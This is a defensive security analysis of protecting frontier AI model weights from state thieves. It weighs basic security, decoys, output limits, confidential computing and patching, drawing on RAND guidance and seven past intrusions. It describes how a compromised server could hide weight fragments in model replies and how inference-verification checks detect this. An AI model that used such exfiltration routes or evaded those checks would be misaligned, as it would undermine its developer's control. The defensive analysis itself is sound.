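Standards authors such as Ross and Pillitteri supply the premise and the list of measures, and engineering papers such as *PHANTOM* aim to make decoys more convincing. The most direct argument for using decoys early comes from companies that sell them. O'Neil (2026), in *Deception Should Not Be a Luxury Control*, compares decoys with multi-factor authentication, which once needed hardware tokens and dedicated engineers and is now a standard first step. He argues that cloud computing and automation have removed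 similar obstacles for decoys, and that a company already using the cloud can benefit from them without a large security team. He recommends designing decoys alongside other detection from the start.

O'Neil works for Tracebit, which sells decoys, and his essay ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. It gives no figures on how many intruders decoys catch. His claim that decoys produce few alarms and need less tuning than behavioral rules is still consistent with the calculation above, which readers can check without relying on a vendor. The comparison with multi-factor authentication is weaker, because a second login check blocks an intruder without anyone having to act. His view that a small team can manage decoys is plausible for planting them, but less so for answering the alarms.

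Vendors also have a reason to treat all deception tools as one product, from free planted keys to paid networks of fake servers, but buyers should evaluate them separately. The evidence that decoys cause few false alarms applies to any decoy that honest users leave alone, so a company can get much of the benefit from planted keys and then decide whether a fake server would catch anyone the keys missed.

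The case for adopting diversity early is good only where a company is building something anyway. A developer ordering encryption devices for a new data center can choose two suppliers and train its staff on both before any weights arrive. Replacing half the devices two years later would interrupt links that carry the weights every day.

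## The case for limiting access to the weights before either

Basic security and decoys both have to cover a whole company, which may have thousands of laptops, accounts and servers. The weights are a few very large files on machines that the company can list. Some specialists would therefore first guard those machines and the connections through which the files could leave, then secure the rest of the company.

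*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) argues that AI developers have an option most defenders lack. A developer might be able to cap the data leaving its servers at a level that lets customers get their answers but is too low for a thief to get the weights out, even with complete control of the servers. Most defenders can't do this because a stolen email or page of source code is small enough to send out through almost any connection. The cap would still work against an intruder who has a zero-day, avoids every decoy and goes unnoticed. But it would be hard to work under, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether it is practical.

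### Fewer copies and fewer readers

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers. Making another full copy would require approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Reducing the number of people who can read the weights is harder, because many of them need the weights for their work. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, said that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. He used a calculation to show the danger. If a company is 98 percent sure that each of 50 employees with access would never steal the weights, and the employees act independently, the chance that none of them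 would is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one would is therefore about 64 percent. With ten employees, it would be about 18 percent.

The 98 percent is an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. But the experts RAND consulted estimated a more than 80 percent chance that a top-priority state operation could get closer to the weights by bribing insiders or gaining their cooperation in similar ways, at an average technology company with SL1 security.

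Two-person approval makes a single recruit less useful. With the same 98 percent, the chance that a group of 50 contains at least two thieves is about 26 percent, and the two would still have to find each other. The rule is weaker against an intruder who has taken over two employees' computers and can make a request from one and approve it from the other. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a wait of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that handles the weights, so that someone else has time to notice and block it.

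### Interfaces that never hand over the weights

Most people who use the weights never need to see them. The model uses all or part of the weights to answer a customer's question, and the customer receives only text. RAND wants the same arrangement inside the company. At SL3, even authorized staff cannot read the weights directly and must use one of three kinds of interface.

| Interface | What a researcher can do | What keeps the weights in | Main drawback |
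|---|---|---|---|
| Approved functions | Run a fixed set of operations, such as putting text through the model | Security staff have checked that each function is hard to abuse | Little room for new kinds of experiment |
| Server with an output limit | Run any code on the weights | Very little data can come out | Large results take a long time to arrive |
| Isolated room | Run any code and look at any amount of output | No network connection, and no devices in or out | Researchers have to go there, and it is hard to scale up |

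Approving a function requires considering what repeated calls could reveal. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight, chosen by its position in the file. One call is harmless, but someone could keep calling it until they had the whole model.

The interfaces also create extra work for researchers. RAND noted in 2024 that much of the popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, gives users full access to the weights. That software therefore fits none of the three interfaces, and a company that adopted them would have to rebuild some of the tools or move the work into the isolated room. RAND suggests allowing up to 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, 50 to use an isolated network and 20 to make copies.

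Thiergart and colleagues' draft takes isolation further by putting every system that touches the weights, including training systems, inside "weight enclaves" that run only approved and signed code. Each enclave sits in a single building, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection applies even if nobody detects a theft. Anything too large for that connection has to travel on encrypted disks. They warn that this design may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which would be a serious drawback for a developer whose computers are spread out.

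### How slow a leak has to be

RAND's examples of output limits vary widely in strictness. The table shows how long a thief would need to move a one-terabyte model, or a tenth of it, if they used the full allowance continuously.

| Limit | Whole terabyte | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten gigabits per second) | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 researchers (SL3) | 20 months | 2 months |
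| 5 percent of the weights a year, over all connections (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 KB an hour from one server (SL3) | 285 years | 28.5 years |

At 400 KB an hour, stealing the model would take too long to be practical. The researchers' quotas are far looser, although RAND gives both figures as examples for the same kind of server. Fifty researchers with 1 GB a month each could take out 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of the model. RAND suggests keeping the total below 1 percent a year, which is 10 GB for this model. That would limit each researcher to about 17 MB a month.

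The last column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND says models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight. If the developer stores 16 bits per weight, a thief who copies only 4 has a quarter as much data to move. Many models also have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the weights for any one word, and RAND suggests that a quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Both reductions together would shrink one terabyte to about 63 GB, which 50 researchers could move in under six weeks.

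RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they look, and preferably even smaller. Later evidence supports this advice. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that thieves could probably compress weights more than tenfold, though most of their evidence comes from small models.

Another weakness of a monthly quota is that someone can use it all at once. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could take 50 GB on the last evening of a month and another 50 GB the next morning, together a tenth of the model. An hourly limit prevents this and gives the security team time to act on an alarm. Even if nobody answered the alarm for a weekend, a thief limited to 400 KB an hour could take only about 25 MB.

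How much delay is enough depends on why the weights matter. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests that if leaking the weights takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has it. This is reasonable if the worry is a competitor. Nevo was more worried about someone using a model to do something terrible, and then it matters little that its owner has since built a better one.

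### Whether people can work under a limit

The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

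For research, the supporters have the better case, provided the company builds the tools. Nevo gives the example of a graph of some statistic about the weights. At 400 KB an hour, a one-megabyte image of the graph would take two and a half hours to leave the server. The thousand numbers plotted in it, at four bytes each, would take 36 seconds, and the researcher's own computer could draw the graph. Nevo argues that people can't take in more than about 100 bits per second, so a strict limit need not stop them from learning what they want to know. Some interpretability research may still require unrestricted access to large parts of the weights, though experts dispute this. Nevo would have those researchers work in the isolated room.

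Servers that answer customers are much harder to limit, because they have to send data out. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits (12.5 GB) a day. RAND's SL4 limit would allow 50 GB of output a year for a one-terabyte model, which ChatGPT would have used up within four days. A company could spread its traffic over many servers, each with its own limit, but a thief who controlled enough of them could take a different piece of the weights from each.

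Researchers have since proposed two ways around this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a system that lets a lot of data leave but checks that it consists of real answers. A thief in control of a server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's replies by altering the choice of words, so a separate server reruns the model with the same random numbers and checks whether it would have produced the same words. Small differences between runs are normal, so a thief could still hide a little data, but in tests on a 30-billion-parameter model this was less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day, that limit would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200. RAND's tenfold margin would cut the 200 days to 20, which is long enough only if a team is watching.

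The other idea is to shrink the answers so that the limit can be lower. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model shorten its answers to competition mathematics problems and then compressed them, which left 3 to 4 percent of the original size. Even at 3 percent of its original size, ChatGPT's 2024 traffic would come to about 137 GB a year, nearly three times RAND's limit for a one-terabyte model.

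They also tried a more extreme setup, in which the strong model never sends text. A weaker model outside the protected servers drafts an answer and improves it using ten yes-or-no replies from the strong one. On easier tests, the weaker model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that only a stronger model had solved before. On harder tests, it solved 7 to 38 percent. The strong model contributed less than these figures suggest, because on most of the easier tests the weaker one did almost as well when it answered its own questions. Customers pay for the strongest model mainly to solve hard problems, so few would accept this as a substitute.

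Opponents of output limits were therefore partly right about customer traffic, where a strict cap is still impractical for a popular service. A looser cap combined with checks on the answers looks feasible. Developers have started with simpler measures, such as the "preliminary" bandwidth controls that Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced in May 2025.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects the weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who controls the server can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The weights reach the chip encrypted, and only an enclave, a sealed-off part of the hardware that even the server's administrator can't look inside, has the key. The enclave runs only code that the company has approved and signed, and that code returns answers but never weights.

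*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a model can run almost as fast with confidential computing on as with it off, once engineers have tuned the software and settings. Developers can therefore no longer easily reject this protection for being slow.

There is still some doubt about how much it protects the weights. The Blackwell tests describe the weights as encrypted even in the chip's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says they are unencrypted there, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow, and that the hardware only controls which programs may read them. Whether they are encrypted in memory makes little difference against an intruder on the network but could matter a lot against someone who can tamper with the chip. Thiergart and colleagues support the more cautious view, noting that makers of commercial chips exclude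 physical attacks from their security promises and that Blackwell's protection depends partly on an enclave in the server's ordinary processor. Researchers have broken such enclaves several times, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's design, cites published attacks on AMD's and Intel's versions.

A thief may also be able to reveal the weights by combining several operations that are each allowed, and Thiergart and colleagues say that current products have nothing to prevent this. The company also still has to trust whoever approves the signed code, so confidential computing is a good reason to worry less about a hacked server but not about a dishonest engineer who can sign code.

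### What gets past the limits

The limits depend on the systems that enforce them. If software counts each researcher's output, an intruder who takes over the administrator's account can raise the quota or switch off the counter. This is why RAND moves the limit into hardware at SL4, for example by using cables that can carry only a little data, which a remote intruder can't replace.

The hardware limit can't always apply, because the company sometimes has to copy the whole file, such as when it opens a new data center. Such a copy has to be exempt from the limit, and a state intruder would have good reason to wait for one. During the copy, only the approval rules and the people who follow them protect the weights.

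A limit also doesn't stop a thief from training an imitation on the model's answers, since customers are supposed to receive those answers. Nevo adds that an intruder on the company's own network might be able to collect them faster than a customer could, and with less monitoring.

The biggest gap is research know-how, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A 10,000-word description of a new training method takes about 60 KB as plain text, so a server limited to sending 400 KB an hour could send it in nine minutes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of such methods could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. Unlike a thief with the weights, it would still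 have to pay for the training.

They recommend compartmentalizing these secrets so that few people and systems hold all of them. They expect this to interfere with daily work more than protecting weights does, because it restricts conversations and documents as well as one kind of file. They treat it as an addition to weight security, partly because someone with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. They think a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it believes thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

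### Whether this is basic security under another name

Some of these measures are basic security applied to the weights. Deleting spare copies, removing permissions and putting the weights on their own network are forms of access control and segmentation, and RAND already asks SL2 companies to consolidate their copies on a limited number of monitored systems. A company that puts these measures first is mostly changing the order of familiar work. The order matters because a security team could spend a year updating 5,000 laptops and still leave hundreds of people able to copy the weights.

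A company could satisfy every item on an ordinary security checklist without having output limits or confidential computing, so these are a separate choice. Patching and logging mostly take up the security team's time, whereas output limits slow down researchers and affect products, so a security chief can't introduce them without the support of the company's leaders. This may explain why a company would put them off even when it has the staff to introduce them.

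Limits on access to the weights still require some basic security. The company can't find forgotten copies of the weights without an inventory of its machines. It also needs to know every connection out of the protected area and to secure the accounts of the few people who can change the rules. But it needs these for perhaps a few dozen administrators and one part of the network, which is a much smaller job than securing the whole company. A team with one spare month could start by searching for copies of the weights and deleting those that nobody needs, then reduce the number of people who can read the rest, and then set the output limit.

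## How state intruders got in, and what stopped or exposed them

Victims and investigators have published detailed accounts of several state intrusions since 2020. Some of the spies came in through an old flaw or a forgotten account, as people who put basic security first tend to imagine. Others used a zero-day that no patch could have stopped, which is the threat people who want decoys early tend to imagine.

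### Seven intrusions compared

The intruders in the table wanted email, phone records or source code rather than model weights, but they had to get in and avoid notice just as a weight thief would.

| Intrusion | Way in | Did a patch or basic control exist? | How the intruder spread | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds customers, 2020 (Russia) | Malicious code in a supplier's genuine software updates | Not against the updates; blocking outgoing connections would have disarmed them | Stolen passwords and forged logins | FireEye, a security company and a victim, saw a second phone registered to an employee's account |
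| Microsoft's corporate network, 2021 (China) | A hacked device at a company Microsoft had bought | Yes, checking the device before connecting it | Reused an employee's login token | Microsoft missed the hacked device; the intrusion ran from April to August |
| Microsoft's email service, 2023 (China) | Forged logins, made with a stolen signing key | Partly; the key was overdue for retirement, but a second flaw was unknown | No need to spread | The US State Department, from its own alert on mailbox logs |
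| Microsoft's own email, 2023–24 (Russia) | Guessed password on an old test account | Yes, a second login check | An old application with too much access | Microsoft's security team, after about seven weeks |
| MITRE, 2024 (linked to China) | Two zero-days in a remote-access product | No patch at the time | A stolen administrator account | MITRE, about three months later |
| US telecoms companies, disclosed 2024 (China) | Stolen passwords and known flaws in network equipment | Yes | Between routers and connected companies | US officials; at T-Mobile, its own engineers |
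| BRICKSTORM campaign, 2025 (China) | Often unknown; some zero-days | Partly; the devices were usually unmonitored | Real logins and built-in tools | Investigators, after an average of 393 days |

The 2021 and 2023 Microsoft cases come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of government and industry experts that the US government set up to study major incidents. The BRICKSTORM figures come from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a yearly review by Mandiant, the Google incident-response firm that named the campaign's malware. The other four cases come from public statements by the victims and American agencies.

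Three of the seven intrusions began with an ordinary security gap. According to Microsoft, a Russian intelligence group guessed the password of a test account that had no second login check. It then used an old application with far more access than it needed to read senior executives' email. Requiring a second login check, or removing unused accounts every year, would probably have blocked this route. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not investigate this case, but it noted that the intruders also reached source code and internal systems.

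The telecoms intrusions by a group that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon look similar. In August 2025 American agencies and their allies said the intruders were having considerable success with publicly known flaws, and that no use of a zero-day had been seen. A patch for one of the flaws had been available since 2018. American officials also described an administrator account at one company that could reach more than 100,000 routers, so an intruder who took over that account would have had little need to break into anything else.

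The hacked device in the 2021 intrusion belonged to an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software company that Microsoft bought in April 2020. Microsoft believes that a Chinese group it calls Storm-0558 had compromised the device before the purchase. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login. An AI company runs the same risk if it buys a start-up and connects the start-up's laptops to its network on the first day.

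At SolarWinds and MITRE, better patching would not have kept the intruders out. Russian intelligence hid code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers let the code in by installing them. But CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, told a senator in 2021 that a firewall blocking outgoing connections from the Orion servers, the simplest form of output limit, would have neutralized the code. CISA had seen networks where such a block kept the intruders from getting any further.

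MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the official list of known software flaws, followed advice from its supplier and the government to update and harden the remote-access product. By then the intruders had moved on to the servers that host its virtual machines, and MITRE did not notice until April 2024. It reported no sign that they had reached its main corporate network, which is separate from the research network they broke into. Keeping the networks separate therefore seems to have limited the theft, which patching could not prevent.

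### The stolen signing key

The 2023 intrusion supports both camps. Storm-0558 read mailboxes belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It got in with a Microsoft signing key, a secret number that proves a login is genuine, which lets anyone who holds it issue their own logins.

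Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It was still replacing keys for its consumer accounts by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after the process caused a major outage. It had no alert for keys that were too old. Retiring a key on time is basic security. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

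The key was only for consumer accounts, but a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's login checks let it open business accounts too, including government mailboxes. By March 2024 Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses but still did not know how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Without that knowledge, a company can't be sure that patching or access control would have prevented the theft, though it is fairly certain that a retired key would have been useless to the thief.

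AI developers hold secrets that work in much the same way. A thief who stole the key that decrypts the weights, or the one that signs the code allowed to run on them, could gain access without spreading through the network. Replacing such keys on schedule is tedious and interrupts services, which is roughly why Microsoft stopped doing it.

The ordinary gaps in these cases are also weaker evidence for basic security than they look. A state usually has several ways in and can hold the more valuable ones in reserve, so an intruder that guessed a password might have got in another way if guessing had failed. After Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, it almost immediately saw Storm-0558 trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, or tricking people into giving up access. The key could open nearly any mailbox on the service, and without it the group had to go back to fooling people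 one at a time, so basic security made its work harder but didn't make it give up.

### What gave the intruders away

The published accounts of how victims found the seven intrusions don't mention decoys. Usually someone raised the alarm after looking closely at a login or a log entry. About nine months after the first malicious SolarWinds updates went out, FireEye's staff uncovered the operation by looking into why one employee seemed to have two phones.

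The State Department's discovery took more preparation. Its security team had written a custom rule to detect unusual mailbox access, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, based on three years of experience with odd mailbox activity. The rule raised several alerts in June 2023. The activity could have been normal and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16.

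The log that the rule relied on came only with a more expensive license, which few, if any, of the other victims had. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, buying the log would not have been enough, because few organizations analyzed it in detail. Microsoft, which ran the service, had not itself noticed the theft.

CISA later imitated the intruders' technique and concluded that they could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. A good log has this advantage over a decoy, because a careful intruder can avoid a fake server, but nobody can read a mailbox without the mail system handling the request. The equivalent at an AI company is the log that records each read of the model weights, if someone examines it as patiently.

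In the same case, the stolen key became an accidental tripwire once Microsoft cancelled it. No legitimate system used it after that, so any attempt to sign a login with it had to come from the intruder. Microsoft used those attempts to work out how far the intrusion had gone. If Microsoft had retired the key in 2021 and set an alarm on it, the first forged login in May 2023 could have failed and exposed the intruder immediately.

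A developer can copy this cheaply by leaving an alarm on the old credential when it retires a key or closes an account. An intruder who stole the credential while it still worked has no reason to suspect a decoy, so the usual objection that skilled intruders would recognize decoys mostly doesn't apply. But the method depends on the developer retiring its credentials, which is basic security.

Response was often slower than detection. Microsoft cancelled the key on June 24, eight days after the State Department's call. It had first assumed the intruders were using stolen passwords or hacked devices, the usual explanations. An AI lab would need to respond much faster if its weights could be stolen in 13 minutes.

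T-Mobile said that in 2024 intruders tried to enter from another provider's network, but its staff noticed and it cut the connection before they reached sensitive customer data. It could not say for certain that they belonged to Salt Typhoon. T-Mobile stopped them because people were watching its own equipment and it could quickly disconnect a business partner.

### What the yearly figures add

Seven cases are too few to settle how states usually get in, so the larger yearly counts are useful. Besides Mandiant's, the best known is the Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecoms company Verizon, whose main results appear in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Google's threat researchers count zero-days, most recently in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

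| What they counted | Latest figure | A year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited flaw | 31% | 20% | Verizon |
| Intrusions that began with an exploited flaw | 32% | Also the most common way in | Mandiant |
| Median time before discovery, all intrusions | 14 days | 11 days | Mandiant |
| Median time before discovery, espionage | 122 days | n/a | Mandiant |
| Victims who found the intrusion themselves | 52% | 43% | Mandiant |
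| Victims who heard from an outsider | 34% | 43% | Mandiant |
| Zero-days that attackers used | 90 | 78 | Charrier and colleagues |

Exploited flaws are now the most common way in, according to both Verizon and Mandiant. Their share in Verizon's data rose from 20 percent the previous year, a figure given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, and passed that of stolen passwords for the first time. This may support patching, but the shares combine zero-days with flaws that had an available patch. They also combine spies with criminals, and in Mandiant's data 41 percent of the groups were after money and only 16 percent were spying.

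Charrier and colleagues attributed at least ten of the 90 zero-days they counted to groups linked to China, twice as many as the year before. Just over half of the zero-days they attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances. Edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, sit at the border of a company's network. They usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so an intruder who takes one over can work out of that software's view.

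Using a zero-day no longer marks an intruder as a state, either. Charrier and colleagues attributed nine zero-days to groups probably or certainly after money. For the first time, they also traced more zero-days to companies that sell spying tools than to traditional state espionage groups. A government that can't find its own zero-days can therefore buy access to them.

In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures". The telecoms case and Microsoft's test account fit this explanation. But the claim covers all intrusions, and most of those are carried out by people who would not use a zero-day on one company.

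### How much a patient intruder could carry out

Espionage groups go unnoticed for a median of 122 days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* explains that they use tools already on the network, act like ordinary administrators and remove their traces. An output limit therefore has to hold for at least 122 days.

The next table applies RAND's example limits to a one-terabyte model. It assumes the worst case, in which the intruder uses the whole allowance from the first day until discovery.

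| Limit | 122 days (espionage median) | 393 days (BRICKSTORM average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 researchers | 200 GB | 650 GB |
| 5 percent of the weights a year | 17 GB | 54 GB |
| 400 KB an hour from one server | 1.2 GB | 3.8 GB |

RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the file. On that assumption, the loosest limit fails against even a typical spy. The 5 percent limit would still work against an intrusion as long as BRICKSTORM's, but with less than half of its margin left. Only the strictest limit would protect the weights from an intruder who went unnoticed for several years.

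Ordinary logs also don't go back far enough to cover long intrusions. Mandiant notes that companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. After a 393-day intrusion, the logs for the first 303 days are gone, including those from the day the intruder arrived. The company then can't tell how the intruder got in or what they took, and may have to assume the worst. Keeping logs for two or three years on only the few systems that touch the weights would cost much less than keeping all logs that long.

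The share of victims who heard from outsiders probably understates how much espionage victims depend on luck to learn of an intrusion. In another 14 percent of Mandiant's cases, the intruder told the victim, as ransomware attackers do. Excluding those cases, outsiders were the source about 40 percent of the time. Spies don't send ransom notes, and a company whose weights have been copied by a spy may have no customers who could notice anything wrong.

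### The intrusions nobody has found

Every number so far covers only detected intrusions. Charrier and colleagues say their figure of 14 zero-days in edge devices is probably too low because those devices are hard to monitor. Old cases also keep turning up. VPN Central's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast* reports that Google first counted 75 zero-days for 2024 and later raised the figure to 78.

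The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose states carry out 100 intrusions, half through ordinary gaps and half through zero-days, and investigators find 60 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second. They will count 30 and 10, and conclude that ordinary gaps account for three quarters of state intrusions when the true share is half. The detection rates are invented, but it is plausible that investigators find a smaller share of zero-day intrusions, because an intruder who hides in an unmonitored device is harder to find than one who logs in from an unusual location.

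The signing-key theft shows how easily an intrusion can go unrecorded. If the State Department had bought the cheaper license, the intrusion might have continued for months longer or never been discovered.

A second bias works in the opposite direction and gets less attention. Published cases are mostly failures, because a company that stops a state intruder on the first day, or whose decoy works, has little to publish. The absence of decoys from these cases is therefore weak evidence about how well decoys work. The bias understates the value of basic security just as much, since nobody writes a report about the hundreds of networks where an intruder tried a few passwords and gave up.

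Given both biases, the cases are better evidence about what happens after entry than about how intruders get in. Whether they used a zero-day or a guessed password, the intruders spent weeks or months on systems where somebody could have noticed them. That supports spending early on detection, but the detection that worked was careful reading of logs.

### Patching in the year of 100,000 flaws

The case for patching everything first became harder to defend in 2026, when the number of newly recorded flaws more than doubled. Each flaw on the official list gets an identifier called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes one counting service's totals of 97,664 CVEs for 2026 as of November 14 and 48,150 for all of 2025. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by November 18. In July, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) reported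 that the number was running more than 46 percent above the original forecast by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, partly because researchers were using AI to look for flaws.

If 5 percent of all recorded flaws affect products an AI developer uses, and someone needs 15 minutes to decide how urgent each one is, this work would have taken about 600 hours in 2025. In 2026 it would have taken 1,250 hours by mid-November, or 31 weeks of one person's time, not counting the time to install updates.

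Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, puts the share at 1.4 percent for the first half of the year in *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. At that rate, attackers would use about 70 of the 5,000 flaws facing the developer in the example. They were no more likely to use flaws that researchers found with AI, having used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 percent.

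VulnCheck gets its 1.4 percent by dividing the number of flaws that attackers were first seen using in a period by the number published in that period. Some of the flaws in the first group are older, so the ratio isn't the chance that a new flaw will become a problem. Of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, attackers used 422 that year, about 1 percent, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*. Because attackers also start using older flaws, a team that looks only at this month's announcements will miss some that matter, as the telecoms companies did with the one from 2018.

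The number of exploited flaws is rising even as the share falls. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news article on research by Google's threat analysts, reports that attackers used 141 distinct flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The analysts attribute the increase mainly to faster use of flaws that already had patches, and suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and find what the patch fixed. If so, publishing a patch now helps attackers exploit the flaw in systems that haven't yet installed it.

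Attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw within days. In February 2026 the supplier BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw in its software that an AI agent had found. One group of attackers was using it within four days, and five more were using it within seven. RAND's 21-day patching limit for production systems at SL2 would have been too late for all six groups, and its seven-day limit at SL3 would have been little better. Some of these attackers only wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but a state could have used the same flaw.

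Two measures of how quickly attackers exploit flaws differ widely but are compatible. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first use was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Kutscher gives Mandiant's average as minus seven days, meaning that attackers started a week before the patch came out on average. VulnCheck's median covers a wide range of flaws, while Mandiant's average covers those it meets in its work, and a few that intruders exploited for months before a patch can pull that average down. Patching within weeks still gets ahead of many attackers, but even a perfect team would often be too late for the flaws that spies prefer.

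CISA has drawn the practical conclusion for US government agencies. Its June directive, which CISA (2026) announced as a way to fix high-risk flaws quickly while deferring the rest, replaces a single deadline with four questions:

- Can someone reach the affected system from the internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
- Can they automate the whole attack?
- Would they gain partial or full control?

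The answers produce 16 combinations. Agencies have three days to patch in the most dangerous ones, according to Tenable (2026), which sells tools for managing security flaws. CISA's acting director urged other organizations to adopt similar rules, the law firm blog Inside Privacy reports. Patching within three days would have been fast enough to block all six groups in the BeyondTrust case.

The first question is the most useful one against a state, because a company knows in advance whether a system faces the internet. The second helps only those who are not among the early victims, since a flaw isn't on any list when attackers first use it. The three flaws that intruders used most often for entry in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, according to SecurityWeek. A developer could put such software behind its remote-access system, or avoid using it near the weights,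 and then worry much less about how fast it patches. It would still have to watch the remote-access system very closely, as MITRE's experience shows.

So the surge weakens the rule that a company should finish patching before it does anything else, but it makes fast patching of a few exposed systems more valuable. The time saved on the other 98 percent could go into logs, tripwires or limits on access. Deferring those updates carries some risk, since a state may choose a flaw precisely because nobody has been seen using it. But a flaw is a much smaller problem on a machine that can't reach the weights or be reached from outside than on the company's remote-access gateway.

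AI could upset this balance. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker was a criminal who planned to use it widely, but Google also found Chinese, North Korean and Russian state groups using AI to look for flaws, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. Defenders are also finding flaws faster than software makers fix them. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws with its models, but only 126 had been published as CVEs by mid-year. Not every finding is a real or serious flaw, but a state with a similar model may be searching the same code, and it could exploit any real flaws that remain unfixed as zero-days.

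For the most dangerous flaws, CISA requires agencies to install the patch and check whether someone has already broken in. State intruders make this check necessary. Kutscher reports that the BRICKSTORM malware routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up of infected devices.

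## What trials of decoys have found

The seven intrusions provide little evidence about decoys, so evidence on whether decoys catch skilled intruders has to come from trials. CISA did not wait for this evidence and in September 2026 urged organizations to deploy decoys, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots to catch hackers*. The trials are also relevant to how much other security a company needs before decoys are worth planting.

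### The British trials

In 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out to collect evidence on decoys across the country. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception*, it wanted to learn how well decoys uncover intruders who are already inside, how well they catch new ones, and whether attackers behave differently once they know that decoys are in use nationally.

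The NCSC's *Cyber deception trials* (2025), published in December 2025, gives lessons from a project that had by then involved 121 organizations, 14 companies that sell decoys, and 10 product trials in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment. The agency concluded that decoys can work but take planning. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports that most of the organizations thought decoys could be of real value, especially for detecting new kinds of threat.

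The NCSC also found that decoys can give defenders some visibility into old or unusual systems. This could help an AI company detect intrusions on the unmonitored edge devices that state groups favor. A fake password stored on a firewall would raise an alarm when someone tried it elsewhere, even if the firewall recorded nothing.

Organizations had more trouble setting decoys up. Many did not know where to start, and those without a clear strategy risked buying tools that produced noise. Sellers also used the same words for different things. Badly configured decoys could miss intruders, give their owners false confidence or let attackers in. The NCSC warned that decoys need regular updates as the network changes.

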